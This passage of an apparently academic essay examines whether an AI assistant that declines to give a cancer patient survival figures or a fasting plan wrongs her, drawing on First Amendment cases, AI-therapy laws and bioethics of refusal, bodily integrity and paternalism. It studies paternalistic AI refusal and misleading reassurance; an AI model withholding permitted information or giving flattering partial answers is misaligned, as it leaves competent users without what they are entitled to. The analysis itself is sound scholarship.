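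Now suppose that no such law exists and the company itself instructs its assistant not to give the figures. The woman is then like the caller to whom the pharmacy would not quote a price. Even if the company has the same reason as the legislator, she has no First Amendment claim, because the amendment restrains governments.

The instruction is better understood as the company's decision about what its own product will say than as interference with a willing source. She might object that the assistant is the willing source, since it could produce the figures and perhaps would without the instruction. But being able to produce the figures doesn't make it willing to tell her, and American courts do not treat a chatbot as a person with a right to speak. A hospital that wants to give patients the figures, but rents a model whose builder forbids it, is closer to a blocked source. Even then, it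 is another company that blocks the hospital, which can still give patients the figures in a printed leaflet.

A state can also restrict AI speech without a ban, by making developers liable for their models' answers. The free-speech group FIRE, in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. One plaintiff is a Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a blood clot in his lung. FIRE argues that developers cannot review every answer in advance, so broad liability could lead them to block whole subjects. It regards such liability as a form of government regulation because courts award the damages, and it cites a 1964 Supreme Court decision that applied the First Amendment to a libel award against the *New York Times*.

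FIRE is an advocacy group, and its prediction does not show that any company has withheld survival figures for this reason. But the fact both sides agreed on in the Virginia case suggests a test: whether the source would speak if the law let it. The woman may have a complaint against the state if only the fear of damages stops the company from giving her the figures, but she has none under free-speech law if the company would withhold them anyway because it thinks they would upset her. Outsiders will often be unable to tell which is the case, because a company can have both reasons.

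### Whether chatbot output is speech

The right to receive speech protects a chatbot's users only if its output counts as speech. An American federal court considered whether it does in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her teenage son died by suicide. She alleged that his conversations with chatbots on the company's app, which lets people talk to invented characters, had contributed to his death. The company and its co-defendants, including Google, asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbots' output was speech that users had a right to receive.

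In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller rely on the rights of young men Oklahoma barred her from selling to. But she was "not prepared to hold", at that stage, that the output was speech, because the defendants had compared it to video games and social media without properly explaining the similarity. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves it to an AI to remove "hateful" posts.

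The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, found the refusal baffling. He argued that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. He thought the defendants had invited the confusion because, at least as the judge described their argument, they relied on users' right to receive content when they could have claimed their own right to publish it. A commentary from AEI, a think tank, objected that if the case depended on users' right to receive speech, it was odd for Conway to rely on Barrett's doubts about platforms' editorial decisions.

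Both objections have some force. The customers in Virginia did not have to show that a price list expressed more than an offer to sell, and survival figures are equally useful to the woman whether or not anyone meant to express something by them. But Blackmun did require a willing speaker. Garcia argued, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, that output is not speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate. The company is the obvious candidate for the speaker, but Goldman suggests it might not want that role because it may later wish to deny that it published anything, for example in a defamation case.

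FIRE supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). *When Chatbots Talk*, a newsletter article by midwesterncitizen, reports that the case has since settled, along with similar suits in several states. A settlement would leave Conway's doubt as one trial judge's provisional view.

In another case, a widow told a federal court in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting, in which her husband died (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Neither lawsuit is a good test of the interest of the woman who wants information about her own illness. She is a competent adult, while one suit concerns a minor and the other concerns harm to third parties. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, defends treating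 AI output as speech because the alternative is to let the government decide which answers an AI may give, and that reasoning does cover her case.

### Laws on what chatbots may say

Some states have already restricted what chatbots may offer. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited the use of AI to provide "mental health and therapeutic decision-making" (state licensing department announcement, IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative and supplementary support. The penalty can reach $10,000 per violation, according to a law firm's summary (Baker Donelson, *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health*). Nevada also restricts AI therapy (Rinehart, *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, 2025). A 2025 California law instead requires chatbot operators to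 keep a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit the sexual material that minors see (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*).

The Illinois act restricts therapy services rather than discussion of particular subjects, so it does not appear to stop an assistant from giving the woman her survival figures. The position is less clear if she says the figures frighten her and asks for help living with them, because a company might worry that the reply would count as therapy. With $10,000 at stake, the company might decline more requests than the act requires, and the state would then be partly responsible for those refusals.

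A challenger could argue that the act keeps willing adults from hearing what a willing company would tell them. Illinois could answer that it is regulating a profession, and that Blackmun expressly left Virginia free to set whatever standards it liked for its pharmacists. The outcome would depend largely on whether a court saw the chatbot's replies as information or as treatment. The blogger levon003 (2025) notes in *An Illinois AI therapy ban* that the act also exempts peer support and religious counselling. Those exemptions make the act harder to defend as a general protection against unlicensed advice about personal problems.

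### Ordering a company to answer

Free-speech law does not give the woman a claim, but a legislature could try to create one, for example by requiring AI assistants to answer competent adults' questions about lawful medical choices. The company would probably object that the state was compelling it to speak.

Technology companies already make this objection to mandatory warnings. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued New York in November 2026 over a law requiring social media platforms to display a warning about young users' mental health. NetChoice argues that the law forces platforms to convey the state's "preferred message", according to The Straits Times' *New York sued over law requiring social media ‘warning label’*. A federal judge blocked a similar Colorado law in November 2025, and Colorado has appealed.

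A duty to answer questions would be less intrusive in one respect, because the state would not write the answer, but the company would still have to supply content it had chosen to leave out. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the case in which Barrett raised her doubts about AI, the Supreme Court treated a private party's selection of other people's content as expressive and required a special justification for interfering with it.

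A California ruling of August 2026 suggests that refusals may be easier to defend as expression than answers are. Judge Edward Davila declined to block a state law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he compared such feeds to "dumb pipes" and to a mirror of the user's own interests, and contrasted them with the moral judgements in the platforms' community guidelines. Techdirt's critical article *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) adds in its headline that recommending speech is not protected. If courts applied this distinction to chatbots, a company's written policy against giving survival figures might have more protection than the figures themselves. The company's claim to protection would be weaker if nobody had adopted such a policy and the model had simply learned to decline in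 training. Barrett's question would then apply to the refusal, since it is unclear whether any human chose it.

The woman therefore gains little from either answer to the question in *Garcia*. If output is speech, she has a claim against a state that bans it, but the company has a defence against an order to produce it. If output is not speech, a state could require the company to answer her, but could just as easily forbid the company from answering. Her right to receive information does not oblige the company to provide any in either case.

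The compelled-speech objection has limits. The law already makes doctors tell patients about alternatives the doctors would rather not mention, so compulsion is sometimes acceptable, although in that case it is justified by the doctor's professional role. The objection also concerns only what the state may enforce. A man may owe his sister an apology even though no court should order him to make it, and a company might likewise owe the woman an answer even though the state may not compel it to give one.

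### The gatekeeper reply

The woman might reply that a company with a dominant assistant is very different from a single pharmacy. Researchers published the survival figures for others to read. If she can reach their work only through the assistant, the company looks more like a gatekeeper between her and willing sources than a source that declines to speak.

This is more convincing for some products than others. If an assistant searches the web for her and drops every page containing survival figures, it is hiding what other people have said, and Davila's comparison with pipes might help her. If the assistant instead writes its own answer, it is not passing on any particular researcher's message, so the company has a better claim to be the speaker.

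A company with many users is not a gatekeeper unless it also controls access. Virginia's ban applied to every pharmacist in the state, while one company's refusal leaves the woman free to use a search engine, a library or a rival assistant. These alternatives matter because she still has to show that the refusal amounts to interference at all. Virginia could not excuse its ban by pointing out that customers could ask for prices in person, but it was plainly interfering with willing speakers. The woman's comparison would be much closer if all the large providers declined to give the figures. If they did so because they feared the same lawsuits, she would again have reason to complain about the state's liability rules.

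Blackmun noted that keeping drug prices secret hurt the poor, the sick and the old most, because they were least able to shop around. A seriously ill woman who no longer sees her oncologist may be just as dependent on the first source she tries. That dependence is a reason for a legislature to consider a duty to answer, and it might help defend one in court. Without such a statute, American free-speech law gives her no claim against the company, because the First Amendment binds governments, not companies, however many people rely on their assistants.

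## Philosophical accounts of what the body adds to the right to refuse

Even if no court would order the company to answer the woman with cancer, she may have a moral claim to an answer. How that claim compares with a patient's right to refuse treatment depends on how much of the patient's right comes from the body. Some writers think an unwanted touch is wrong in itself, while others think it is wrong only because it overrides a decision. Manson and O'Neill start instead from consent, which they describe as lifting an existing prohibition.

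### The body as a separate reason

In *The Nature and Significance of the Right to Bodily Integrity*, Herring and Wall argue that bodily integrity does not reduce to autonomy, because it concerns how a self is joined to the rest of the world. They cite the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who denied that there is an "inner man" apart from the world. On this view, a person sees, works and meets other people through her body rather than steering it from somewhere inside, so a stranger who handles it without permission interferes with her connection to everything else, not just with one of her plans. Herring and Wall conclude that interfering with someone's body needs more justification than interfering with her autonomy alone.

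The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, observed that a client whose architect ignores her can move if she dislikes the house, but she cannot move out of her body.

The best support for this view is an example in Archard's *Informed Consent* (2008), in which someone puts a swab into the open mouth of a sleeping woman without having asked her. The swab does not hurt or harm her, and nobody tests the saliva. Archard expects most people to think that she still has a complaint, and he argues that autonomy cannot explain why. Autonomy matters because people want to lead their own lives, so the choices that deserve protection are "critical" ones, such as whom to marry or which religion to practise, and the swab affects none of these. He concludes that the wrong is a trespass on her body.

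Archard admits that he cannot fully explain why trespass on the body is wrong. If people owned their bodies, rape would be a kind of unauthorised borrowing, which leaves out most of what is wrong with it. If they ruled their bodies as a state rules its territory, a sexual touch could be worse than another touch only because it defied the person's will more seriously, and he thinks that explanation also fails. Herring and Wall's idea that the body joins the self to the world might supply the missing explanation, although a swab disturbs that connection only briefly.

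Other examples support the same conclusion. A doctor who studies a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk without asking does little or no wrong, but one who examines the patient's testicles without asking commits a serious wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that the difference does not seem to depend on how many of the patient's plans each doctor blocks. *Defending an inclusive right to genital and bodily integrity for children* also argues that someone who is not autonomous can still have her bodily integrity violated. Earp explains some of these cases by noting that a drunk adult will sober up and a child will grow up, so others should wait where they safely can and let the person decide for herself. That explanation does not cover patients who will never be able to decide.

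Pugh takes a middle position in *The child's right to bodily integrity and autonomy*, concluding that the adult's right is not wholly reducible to autonomy but remains entwined with it. He separates the right into elements and suggests that different moral considerations may justify them. Two likely elements, in Hohfeld's terms, are the adult's claim that others not touch her and her power to release them from that duty. Mazor (2024), responding to Pugh in *On hypothetical consent, regret, and the capacity for autonomy*, reports that Pugh bases the power on autonomy. The claim may need another basis, since an unconscious patient still has it but cannot use the power.

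If bodily integrity matters separately from autonomy, AI caution is easier to justify than forced treatment. According to *Bodily integrity and autonomy of the youngest children*, a doctor who declines to give a requested treatment interferes only with the patient's autonomous choice, while a doctor who treats her against her will also interferes with her body, which requires stronger justification in law. A company that withholds survival figures is like the doctor who declines, so it needs less justification than a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient.

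Withholding the figures still needs some justification if it interferes with her autonomy at all. Herring and Wall compare two kinds of interference, but they do not claim that interference with autonomy needs no excuse. So even their position does not support step 4 of the argument from the body, which moves from "this ground is missing" to "no ground exists".

Step 2, the claim that AI caution invades nobody's body, is less obvious than it looks because upsetting words have physical effects. Douglas (2025) proposes in *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?* that a person trespasses on someone's body by touching it, or by altering it significantly through a process that does not involve the other person's psychology. Sucking the oxygen out of a sleeping guest's room would count, even if it did him good. In another example, Ingrid truthfully tells Jarvis that a lion is loose in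 the neighbourhood and his stress hormones surge, but Douglas doubts that she trespasses on his body.

He is less sure about effects that pass through the mind unnoticed, such as when flashing lights make a sleeper's foot twitch, and he does not settle where to draw the line. A truthful warning about untreated cancer is much more like Ingrid's than like the flashing lights, so step 2 seems to hold.

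### Autonomy without the body

Autonomy became the leading justification of informed consent in the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who thinks it is the only justification can easily explain why the body is so prominent. Medicine works on bodies, so an unwanted treatment is the usual way for a doctor to overrule a patient's most important decisions.

This view is most convincing when a momentous decision involves only minor physical contact. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness lets a nurse take a blood sample but refuses a transfusion. If the nurse takes a second sample without asking, he wrongs her slightly. If he gives her the transfusion, he wrongs her far more, because he overrides a religious decision she was willing to die for. Both procedures put a needle in her arm, so the puncture can't explain the difference. Her refusal binds him because of what the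 decision means in her life, and the needle matters because he would be using it to take that decision away from her.

Someone who grounds the right to refuse in the body might answer that a transfusion leaves a stranger's blood in the patient's veins, which is a bigger change than losing a sample. But suppose two patients refuse the same transfusion, one because of her faith and the other because she dislikes being attached to a drip. Forcing it on either would be wrong, yet forcing it on the believer seems worse, even though the procedure would do the same to both bodies.

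Forcing treatment on a patient can also wrong her without leaving her worse off. Some Jehovah's Witnesses believe that they must refuse blood, but not that a forced transfusion would send them to hell or breach their integrity. Doctors who transfused such a patient might not make her life worse, even by her own standards, but they would still have overridden a decision that was hers to make.

The example of a magic wand supports this view less than it first appears to. The Stanford entry takes it from the philosopher Brock, who considered a wand that treats an unwilling patient without cutting his skin. Using it on him seems wrong, though nobody touches him. But the wand changes his body without going through his mind, so Douglas could count its use as a trespass. The example shows that touching is not essential to the wrong, but leaves open whether the body is.

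Archard's swab is a harder case for anyone who relies on autonomy alone. The philosopher Joseph Raz offered one reply, that coercion and manipulation by convention treat a person as an object, even when a particular instance has negligible consequences. Archard answers that people who see the swab as a breach of autonomy don't think it is wrong merely by convention. He adds that a barely noticeable jibe does not become as serious as cruel abuse just because both are insults.

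The philosopher Joel Feinberg treated a person as sovereign over a domain that includes her body, and entitled to control everything in it "however trivial it may be", which covers even the swab. A similar idea helps explain a harder case, in which a patient refuses safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact and there is no time to correct him. His refusal is not autonomous in the usual sense, but current practice still forbids doctors to strap him down and operate. If the surgery concerns his domain, he has the final say even when he is misinformed.

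The difficulty is explaining why the domain includes what it does. If a woman's mouth belongs to her domain because it is part of her body, then the body is again a separate reason. If it belongs because control of her mouth matters to how she leads her life, then Archard's objection applies again.

Basing the right to refuse entirely on autonomy is risky in practice, because anyone who doubts that a refusal is autonomous then has an argument for overriding it. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, warns that an overly demanding standard of autonomy would deny authority to people whose decisions deserve respect. A lax standard, however, gives authority to harmful decisions that are not really the person's own.

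For the woman with cancer, Archard's idea of autonomy is more useful than Feinberg's. An assistant's output is not obviously part of her domain, and the company could claim it as part of its own. But if autonomy protects critical choices, how to live with an untreated cancer is surely one of them, and the survival figures bear on it. Archard distinguished critical choices from others to show that autonomy does not explain what is wrong with the swab. The distinction also implies that withholding the figures could matter far more to her autonomy than many touches would, even though no one touches her.

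It does not follow that anyone has to give her the figures. A patient may want the next available organ and fully understand what she is asking for, yet have no right to it because others are ahead of her on the waiting list. The Stanford entry uses this example to show that people have no general right to decide every matter that heavily affects their health. Survival figures are not scarce like organs, so the example is no reason to deny a claim to them. But it does show that a choice can be extremely important to someone without obliging anyone else to provide what she chooses.

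### Consent as a waiver

Manson and O'Neill argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that a person who consents waives existing obligations, prohibitions or rights in controlled and specific ways. For example, a patient who agrees to an operation lifts the prohibition on a surgeon cutting her open, but only for that procedure.

A patient who refuses leaves the prohibition in place. She does not have to create a duty, so her refusal binds the surgeon even if her reasons are poor or she has none. The account also covers the man who misunderstood his surgery. His refusal may not be autonomous, but he has not waived the prohibition, so the doctors still may not operate.

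When a user asks an AI for help, she has no duty to waive. Suppose the woman asks her oncologist to discuss her case with her sister. Her consent releases him from his duty of confidentiality, so he may now talk to the sister. If she asks an assistant for survival figures, her request lifts no prohibition, because the company was already free to supply them. She wants the company to have a duty to supply them, and her consent cannot create one.

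Even when a request lifts a prohibition, as when a patient asks for an operation, the request only makes the act permissible. The surgeon may still decline, which fits the Court of Appeal's conclusion in *Burke* that any duty to treat must come from something other than the patient's autonomy.

This account distinguishes refusals from requests without giving the body any special status, since consent can also lift prohibitions that protect property or confidences. It also doesn't explain why unwanted touching is prohibited. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* similarly describes consent as switching a protective perimeter off and on, and combines this description with a defence based on autonomy. Herring and Wall could accept the same description and say that the perimeter protects the body for reasons specific to the body.

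Manson and O'Neill have separate norms for communication. They see communication as something people do with each other, rather than as passing information along like a substance in a container, and they hold that doing it well requires being intelligible, relevant, accurate and honest. These norms apply even when no one is seeking permission to operate on a patient, so they plausibly apply to AI assistants too. Under them, an assistant could tell the woman plainly that it will not provide survival figures, but it could not tell her that no such figures exist or present the figures for patients who had chemotherapy as if they applied to her.

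The norms govern what a speaker tells people but do not by themselves require anyone to speak. They may also require too little of doctors. If a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk after an excellent explanation, her doctor should make some effort to explain it again, even though he has deceived nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents this as a problem for basing informed consent only on preventing abuses such as deceit and coercion. Suppose the woman learned that median survival was eight months and thought this was the longest she could hope to live, when half of patients live longer than the median. A conscientious source would correct her, and the obvious reason is that she is making an important decision.

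### A blood-pressure reading and a hidden diagnosis

Two medical cases help test these accounts. In one, a competent patient refuses to have her blood pressure taken, and a nurse puts the cuff on her arm anyway while she is dozing. The cuff does her no harm, and he throws the reading away. In the other, a doctor learns that his patient has an untreatable illness that will probably kill her within a year. He thinks she will be happier not knowing, so he tells her her tests were normal. She spends the year in a job she had been planning to leave.

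Hiding the diagnosis is surely the worse wrong. The nurse ignored a refusal that made almost no difference to the patient's life, while the doctor kept his patient from deciding how to spend the rest of her life.

If every interference with the body needed more justification than any interference with autonomy, the nurse's conduct would be harder to justify than the doctor's, which is hard to believe. Herring and Wall's position is more plausible if it means that the body adds weight when other things are equal. On that reading, the cuff's contact with the body adds a little weight, but the lost year outweighs it. Herring and Wall could argue that the hidden diagnosis is a bodily matter too, because the illness advances while the patient does nothing about it. But she could not have stopped the illness, and Douglas leaves open whether merely allowing a change in someone's body can be a trespass.

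Whether the cuff infringes the patient's bodily integrity also depends on the definition used. Earp's definition leaves out mere touching, so the cuff might not infringe her bodily integrity unless briefly squeezing her arm counts as altering its form. On Douglas's account, touching her is enough.

Autonomy easily explains why the doctor's conduct is worse, but it gives the other patient little ground for complaint against the nurse. The nurse overrode her decision about a cuff, but that decision is hardly more critical than choosing a dessert, which is one of Archard's examples of a choice that does not merit this kind of protection.

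The waiver account has the opposite problem. It easily explains the nurse's wrong, because the patient never lifted the prohibition on touching her. But the doctor is not proposing any treatment, so his patient has nothing to consent to. Manson and O'Neill can still condemn him for lying about her tests, but if he had merely said nothing, they would probably need to appeal to a professional duty. The case would be different if he hid her prognosis to keep her taking a drug, because her consent to the drug would then be defective. In either version, the idea of a waiver does not show how the nurse's wrong and the doctor's compare in seriousness.

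The law does not follow the moral ranking, because someone can sue for battery without proving injury but must prove it to sue for a failure to inform. How easily she can sue is therefore a poor guide to how badly she was wronged.

Neither the body nor autonomy alone explains both cases well, which is a reason to prefer a mixed account such as Pugh's. The body helps explain why the reading is wrong at all, and autonomy explains why the lie is much worse.

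The woman's request for survival figures is more like the hidden diagnosis than the blood-pressure reading, but declining it is a milder wrong, if it is a wrong at all. The deceived patient does not know there is anything to ask about, and her doctor had taken on a duty to her. If an assistant openly declines to give the figures, the woman knows what she is missing and can look elsewhere. If it instead gave her vague reassurance about her chances, the company would be closer to the doctor who lied.

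### What the missing touch proves

If Herring and Wall are right, forced treatment differs from AI caution in a way that matters, because it involves touching the patient. A patient treated against her will can complain both about what doctors did to her body and about the decision they overrode. The woman the AI declined to help can complain at most about her decision, so her claim is weaker when the two decisions matter equally. She may still have a claim, and withholding something vital from her may be at least as serious as a harmless touch.

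If the right to refuse treatment rests only on autonomy, the absence of touching does not by itself show that the woman has a weaker claim than a patient, or no claim at all. Either could still be true for another reason. She may be able to find the survival figures easily elsewhere, or the company may never have taken on a duty to inform her. Withholding the figures may also leave the decision with her, though with less information, whereas a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient makes the patient's decision for her.

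## Whether declining to help can wrong a competent adult

The usual view in medical ethics is that a competent patient's refusal binds her doctor, but her request does not. Gert, Bernat and Mogielnicki (1994) argued in *Distinguishing between Patients' Refusals and Requests* that speaking of patients' "choices" obscures this difference, and that the difference matters most for questions of killing and letting die. The Court of Appeal drew a similar line in *Burke*. On this view, the woman with cancer had a right to turn down chemotherapy but has no comparable right to the survival figures and fasting plan she requested.

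In *Care of the Dying*, a student's summary of the article for a college course, Joseph (2002) writes that a decision counts as a refusal only if the patient could express it as "Leave Me Alone." Joseph also mentions a survey in which 97.7% of doctors said they would withhold a ventilator from a dying patient who wanted them to, but only 59.4% would switch one off. Gert and colleagues apparently thought that some doctors had mistaken a refusal for a request.

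Davis and Mathison, by contrast, would call the patient's demand to have her ventilator switched off a request, because somebody has to switch it off. They admit that she could phrase it as a refusal and threaten to sue for battery. Anyone who lets well-being prevail over requests but not over refusals has to classify such cases correctly. The classification matters less to Davis and Mathison, because they think autonomy should prevail for both requests and refusals.

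### Why the value ordering might change

Davis and Mathison start with a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a safe, life-saving transfusion. If the doctor still may not give it, the patient's autonomy must prevail over her well-being. Danger to other people might outweigh her autonomy, but her own good cannot. Most philosophers who would overrule her say that her beliefs are irrational or that her religious community has put undue pressure on her. They deny that her decision is autonomous, without disputing that autonomy prevails over well-being.

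Many writers hold that the request of the man who asks for a lethal drug must be autonomous and must also serve his well-being, for example by relieving his suffering. On this view, well-being can override his autonomous decision, although it could not override the Witness's. Some difference between the two cases ought to explain this.

One possible difference is that the Witness's doctor only allows a death, while the man's doctor causes one. Davis and Mathison reply that hitting someone is normally worse than failing to stop somebody else from hitting him, but not if he has agreed to a boxing match, because his consent removes what made the punch wrong. The man who wants the drug has consented too. If death harms him despite his consent, then it also harms the Witness, and her doctor lets it happen. The distinction has even less force in the case of an AI assistant, because the assistant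 would supply the fasting plan but the woman would do the fasting.

The other possible difference is that the Witness has a negative right and the man at most a positive one. Davis and Mathison accept that this makes his right weaker but deny that it affects the value ordering. For example, someone who has agreed to drive a friend to the airport may cancel if his car breaks down or his child falls ill, since the duty isn't a weighty one, but not because he has decided that the friend would be happier at home.

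They conclude that "this would be too harmful for you" is no better a reason to deny the man's request than to override the Witness's refusal. They answer the worry that doctors would become "scalpels for hire", a phrase they take from Leon Kass, by noting that doctors already perform vasectomies on men who simply want them.

They argue by elimination, so an explanation they did not consider could still justify the asymmetry. The most promising one is that a prescription carries the doctor's professional judgement, and she has some reason not to endorse a drug she thinks will only do harm. This reason might also apply to a fasting plan, which looks like a recommendation even if the assistant advises against fasting. It hardly applies to survival figures, because someone can report them without recommending anything.

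Davis and Mathison still accept that overriding the Witness would be worse than turning the man down, and that a doctor may decline for other reasons, such as scarcity or conscience. They also set a lower threshold for refusals. A person can validly turn down a loan without hearing the terms, but she must be informed to validly accept a treatment. A company might therefore want to know that the woman understands the dangers of a long fast before it gives her a plan. But her being uninformed is no reason to withhold the survival figures, since reading them would help inform her.

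### Consistency in the other direction

Someone who wants to treat refusals and requests alike could instead let well-being prevail in both, as Murphy (2005) does in *Are Patients' Decisions to Refuse Treatment Binding on Health Care Professionals?* Few people think a doctor is bound by an autonomous request for a treatment that is clearly worse for the patient than the alternatives, such as an unproven and needlessly risky one. Murphy says that such requests do not bind because of the danger to the patient. If so, an equally dangerous refusal does not bind a doctor either.

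Murphy considers the rival explanation that doctors need not grant these requests because they have professional autonomy. He rejects it because it would let a willing doctor go ahead, and he thinks even a willing doctor should not. Davis and Mathison think the common objection to a willing doctor going ahead is a mistake, whereas Murphy takes it as given.

The disagreement is therefore about which judgement to give up. Murphy's position looks harder to accept, because it casts doubt on the Witness's refusal, and Davis and Mathison call a general priority for well-being indefensible. But Murphy's conclusion is milder than it sounds, because by a "binding" refusal he means one that creates something like a contract between patient and doctor. He considers separately whether a doctor may treat a patient against her will.

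If Murphy is right, no one owes the woman a fasting plan. Her claim to survival figures is stronger, since he says that doctors should respond to a dangerous refusal by explaining its consequences, which include how long she is likely to live without treatment. So on this point the two opposed views lead to much the same result, at least when she asks a doctor.

### From refusing a drug to obtaining one

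Beauchamp extended the refusal right to requests more directly in *Refusals of Treatment and Requests for Death*, written after two American appeal courts had favoured assisted suicide in 1996. He thought that the value placed on autonomy "spills over" from refusals to requests for help, and that denying help becomes more burdensome as the patient's interest in the choice grows. He expected a right to request assisted suicide to follow, at least in some states. In 1997 the Supreme Court declined in *Vacco* to find such a right in the Constitution.

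The philosopher Jessica Flanigan goes further and argues for a right to self-medicate in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017). Roberts (2020), in *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate*, reconstructs her argument using two people with diabetes. Frida's doctor recommends insulin, but she prefers diet and exercise, and nobody may force her to take the insulin. Karl wants insulin even though his doctor recommends diet and exercise, but no pharmacist will sell it to him without a prescription. Flanigan thinks Karl is entitled to his choice for the same reasons that Frida is entitled to hers.

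Her reasons are that patients usually know better than doctors how health fits with everything else they care about, and that choices about one's own body are especially intimate. The second reason is different from the argument from the body. Nobody touches Karl when a pharmacist turns him away, so his complaint cannot be about an invasion. His body matters because his decision is about it, and the same is true of the woman with cancer.

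In *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (Cato Unbound, 2017), Flanigan accepts that her proposal would give people access to deadly drugs, just as the right to refuse lets them refuse treatment even when refusing could kill them. In The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, she compares officials who keep severely ill patients from unapproved drugs that might save them to a doctor who overrides such a patient's refusal of care.

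Flanigan's argument helps the woman less than it first appears to, because it is aimed mainly at the state. The law stops a willing pharmacist from selling Karl insulin, much as Virginia stopped willing pharmacists from advertising to customers. If a state forbade assistants to write fasting plans for competent adults, Flanigan's argument would count against the ban. But it would not oblige a company to write a plan, just as it does not oblige a manufacturer to produce insulin for Karl. Davis and Mathison similarly distinguish their argument from hers, since she asks what the law should permit and they ask how doctors should rank autonomy and well-being.

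Flanigan's treatment of information is more directly relevant. According to Roberts, she thinks that drug makers must not mislead buyers about risks, but that a maker who openly says it is withholding information deceives nobody. Roberts considers this a shaky basis for a duty to disclose, because makers could escape the duty with a disclaimer. An assistant would meet Flanigan's standard if it openly declined to give the woman survival figures, but not if it gave her an upbeat summary and left the figures out without saying so.

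### When the reason is an insult

In a 2000 article on paternalism and unfair contracts, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave an account of paternalism that does not require coercion. On this account, a company could be paternalistic in declining to help a user, even though declining seems to leave her as free as she was before. If paternalism always limited liberty, declining could hardly be paternalistic. Grill (2015) explains in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons* that, for Shiffrin, paternalism rests on disrespect for a person's judgement or agency in matters that are properly hers. Shiffrin calls it "a special sort of insult" to competent people.

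Declining to help can express that disrespect. If a company withholds survival figures from the woman because it doubts that she will use them sensibly, it treats a decision about her own life as something for the company to manage. On Shiffrin's account, that refusal is paternalistic. Withholding the figures because the company's software is overloaded would also leave her without them, but it would not be paternalistic, because it implies nothing about her.

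Grill finds it unclear whether Shiffrin means that the paternalist must feel disrespect or only that the conduct must display it. The difference matters for AI systems. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, says that AI systems obviously have no intentions. He still thinks an AI health app can be the paternalistic party, because it pursues a goal set for the user's good. He compares it to an older child whose parents have told him to watch his sister. If disrespect must be felt, the app cannot insult anyone, though the people who set its goals can. If displaying disrespect is enough, the user may have a complaint even when no employee ever thought about people like her.

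The philosopher Daniel Groll thinks that acting from the bad motive infringes a right. *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* (Sheintul, 2022) describes Groll's main example. Fatima is damaging her hearing at loud concerts and ignores her doctors' advice to wear earplugs. She can get to tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car, and she will take it whether or not he agrees, so he hides the keys to protect her hearing. Groll thinks Rob infringes her right to be the only person who acts solely or mainly for her own good, but would not have infringed it if he had hidden the keys to save petrol.

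Sheintul objects that ordinary presents would infringe such a right too. If Amy buys her colleague Sam a book for his birthday because she thinks he will enjoy it, she is acting for his good but owes him no apology. It would be different if Sam had said he didn't want a book and Amy gave him one anyway to improve him. Sheintul argues that Amy would then be taking over a decision that belonged to Sam. Sheintul suggests that if paternalism breaches any right, it is a right against others taking over one's own decisions, and that Rob breaches it by interfering with Fatima's choices about her hearing.

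Rob's case seems a poor example of this, though. Sheintul includes possessions among the things that are plausibly a person's own to control, and the keys are Rob's. Fatima may decide what to do about her hearing, but she has no right to decide what happens to his car. The same problem arises with an assistant. The woman has the right to decide how to live with cancer, but the company can claim the right to decide what its product writes.

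Grill supports the point by quoting Kant, who held that people may decide for themselves what makes them happy, but that others may refuse them those things "as long as they have no right to demand them". In Grill's example, you think I should be less friendly to you, and I stay friendly because I believe it will end your isolation. I have substituted my judgement of your good for yours, but I have imposed nothing on you. Grill thinks such substitution is objectionable only when it limits the other person's liberty. Condescension may be a fault, but it is a separate one that occurs in many situations unrelated to paternalism.

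A paternalistic refusal doesn't always breach a claim to help. The best argument for this is that nobody owes help merely because their reason for withholding it is poor. If I have no duty to lend you my ladder, I don't acquire one by rudely deciding that you are too old to climb.

The reply is incomplete, because a bad reason can sometimes make it wrong to withhold something one was otherwise free to withhold. An employer owes no particular applicant a job, but he wrongs an applicant if he rejects her because of her race. But she can invoke a general duty not to discriminate, which binds employers whether or not they owe her the job. Groll's right would have supplied a similar duty against paternalism, but the birthday present case counts heavily against that right. Without such a duty, the woman may reasonably resent the company's attitude, and may deserve an apology for it, without having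 any claim to the figures.

### Where a claim might come from

Davis and Mathison avoid this difficulty by relying on doctors' general duty to provide care. A company's reason for declining to help could fail in the same way only if the user had some claim to help that the reason had to defeat.

The modest duties that strangers owe each other may give a competent adult a claim to help. Suppose a visitor asks a passer-by the way to the casino. He knows and could tell her in five seconds, but he says nothing because he thinks gambling will do her no good. He has surely behaved badly, though a man running for his train could have ignored her without doing wrong. The natural explanation is that she had a slight claim to help, which being in a hurry could outweigh but disapproving of casinos could not. Someone who doubts that strangers have such claims might say the passer-by was merely rude.

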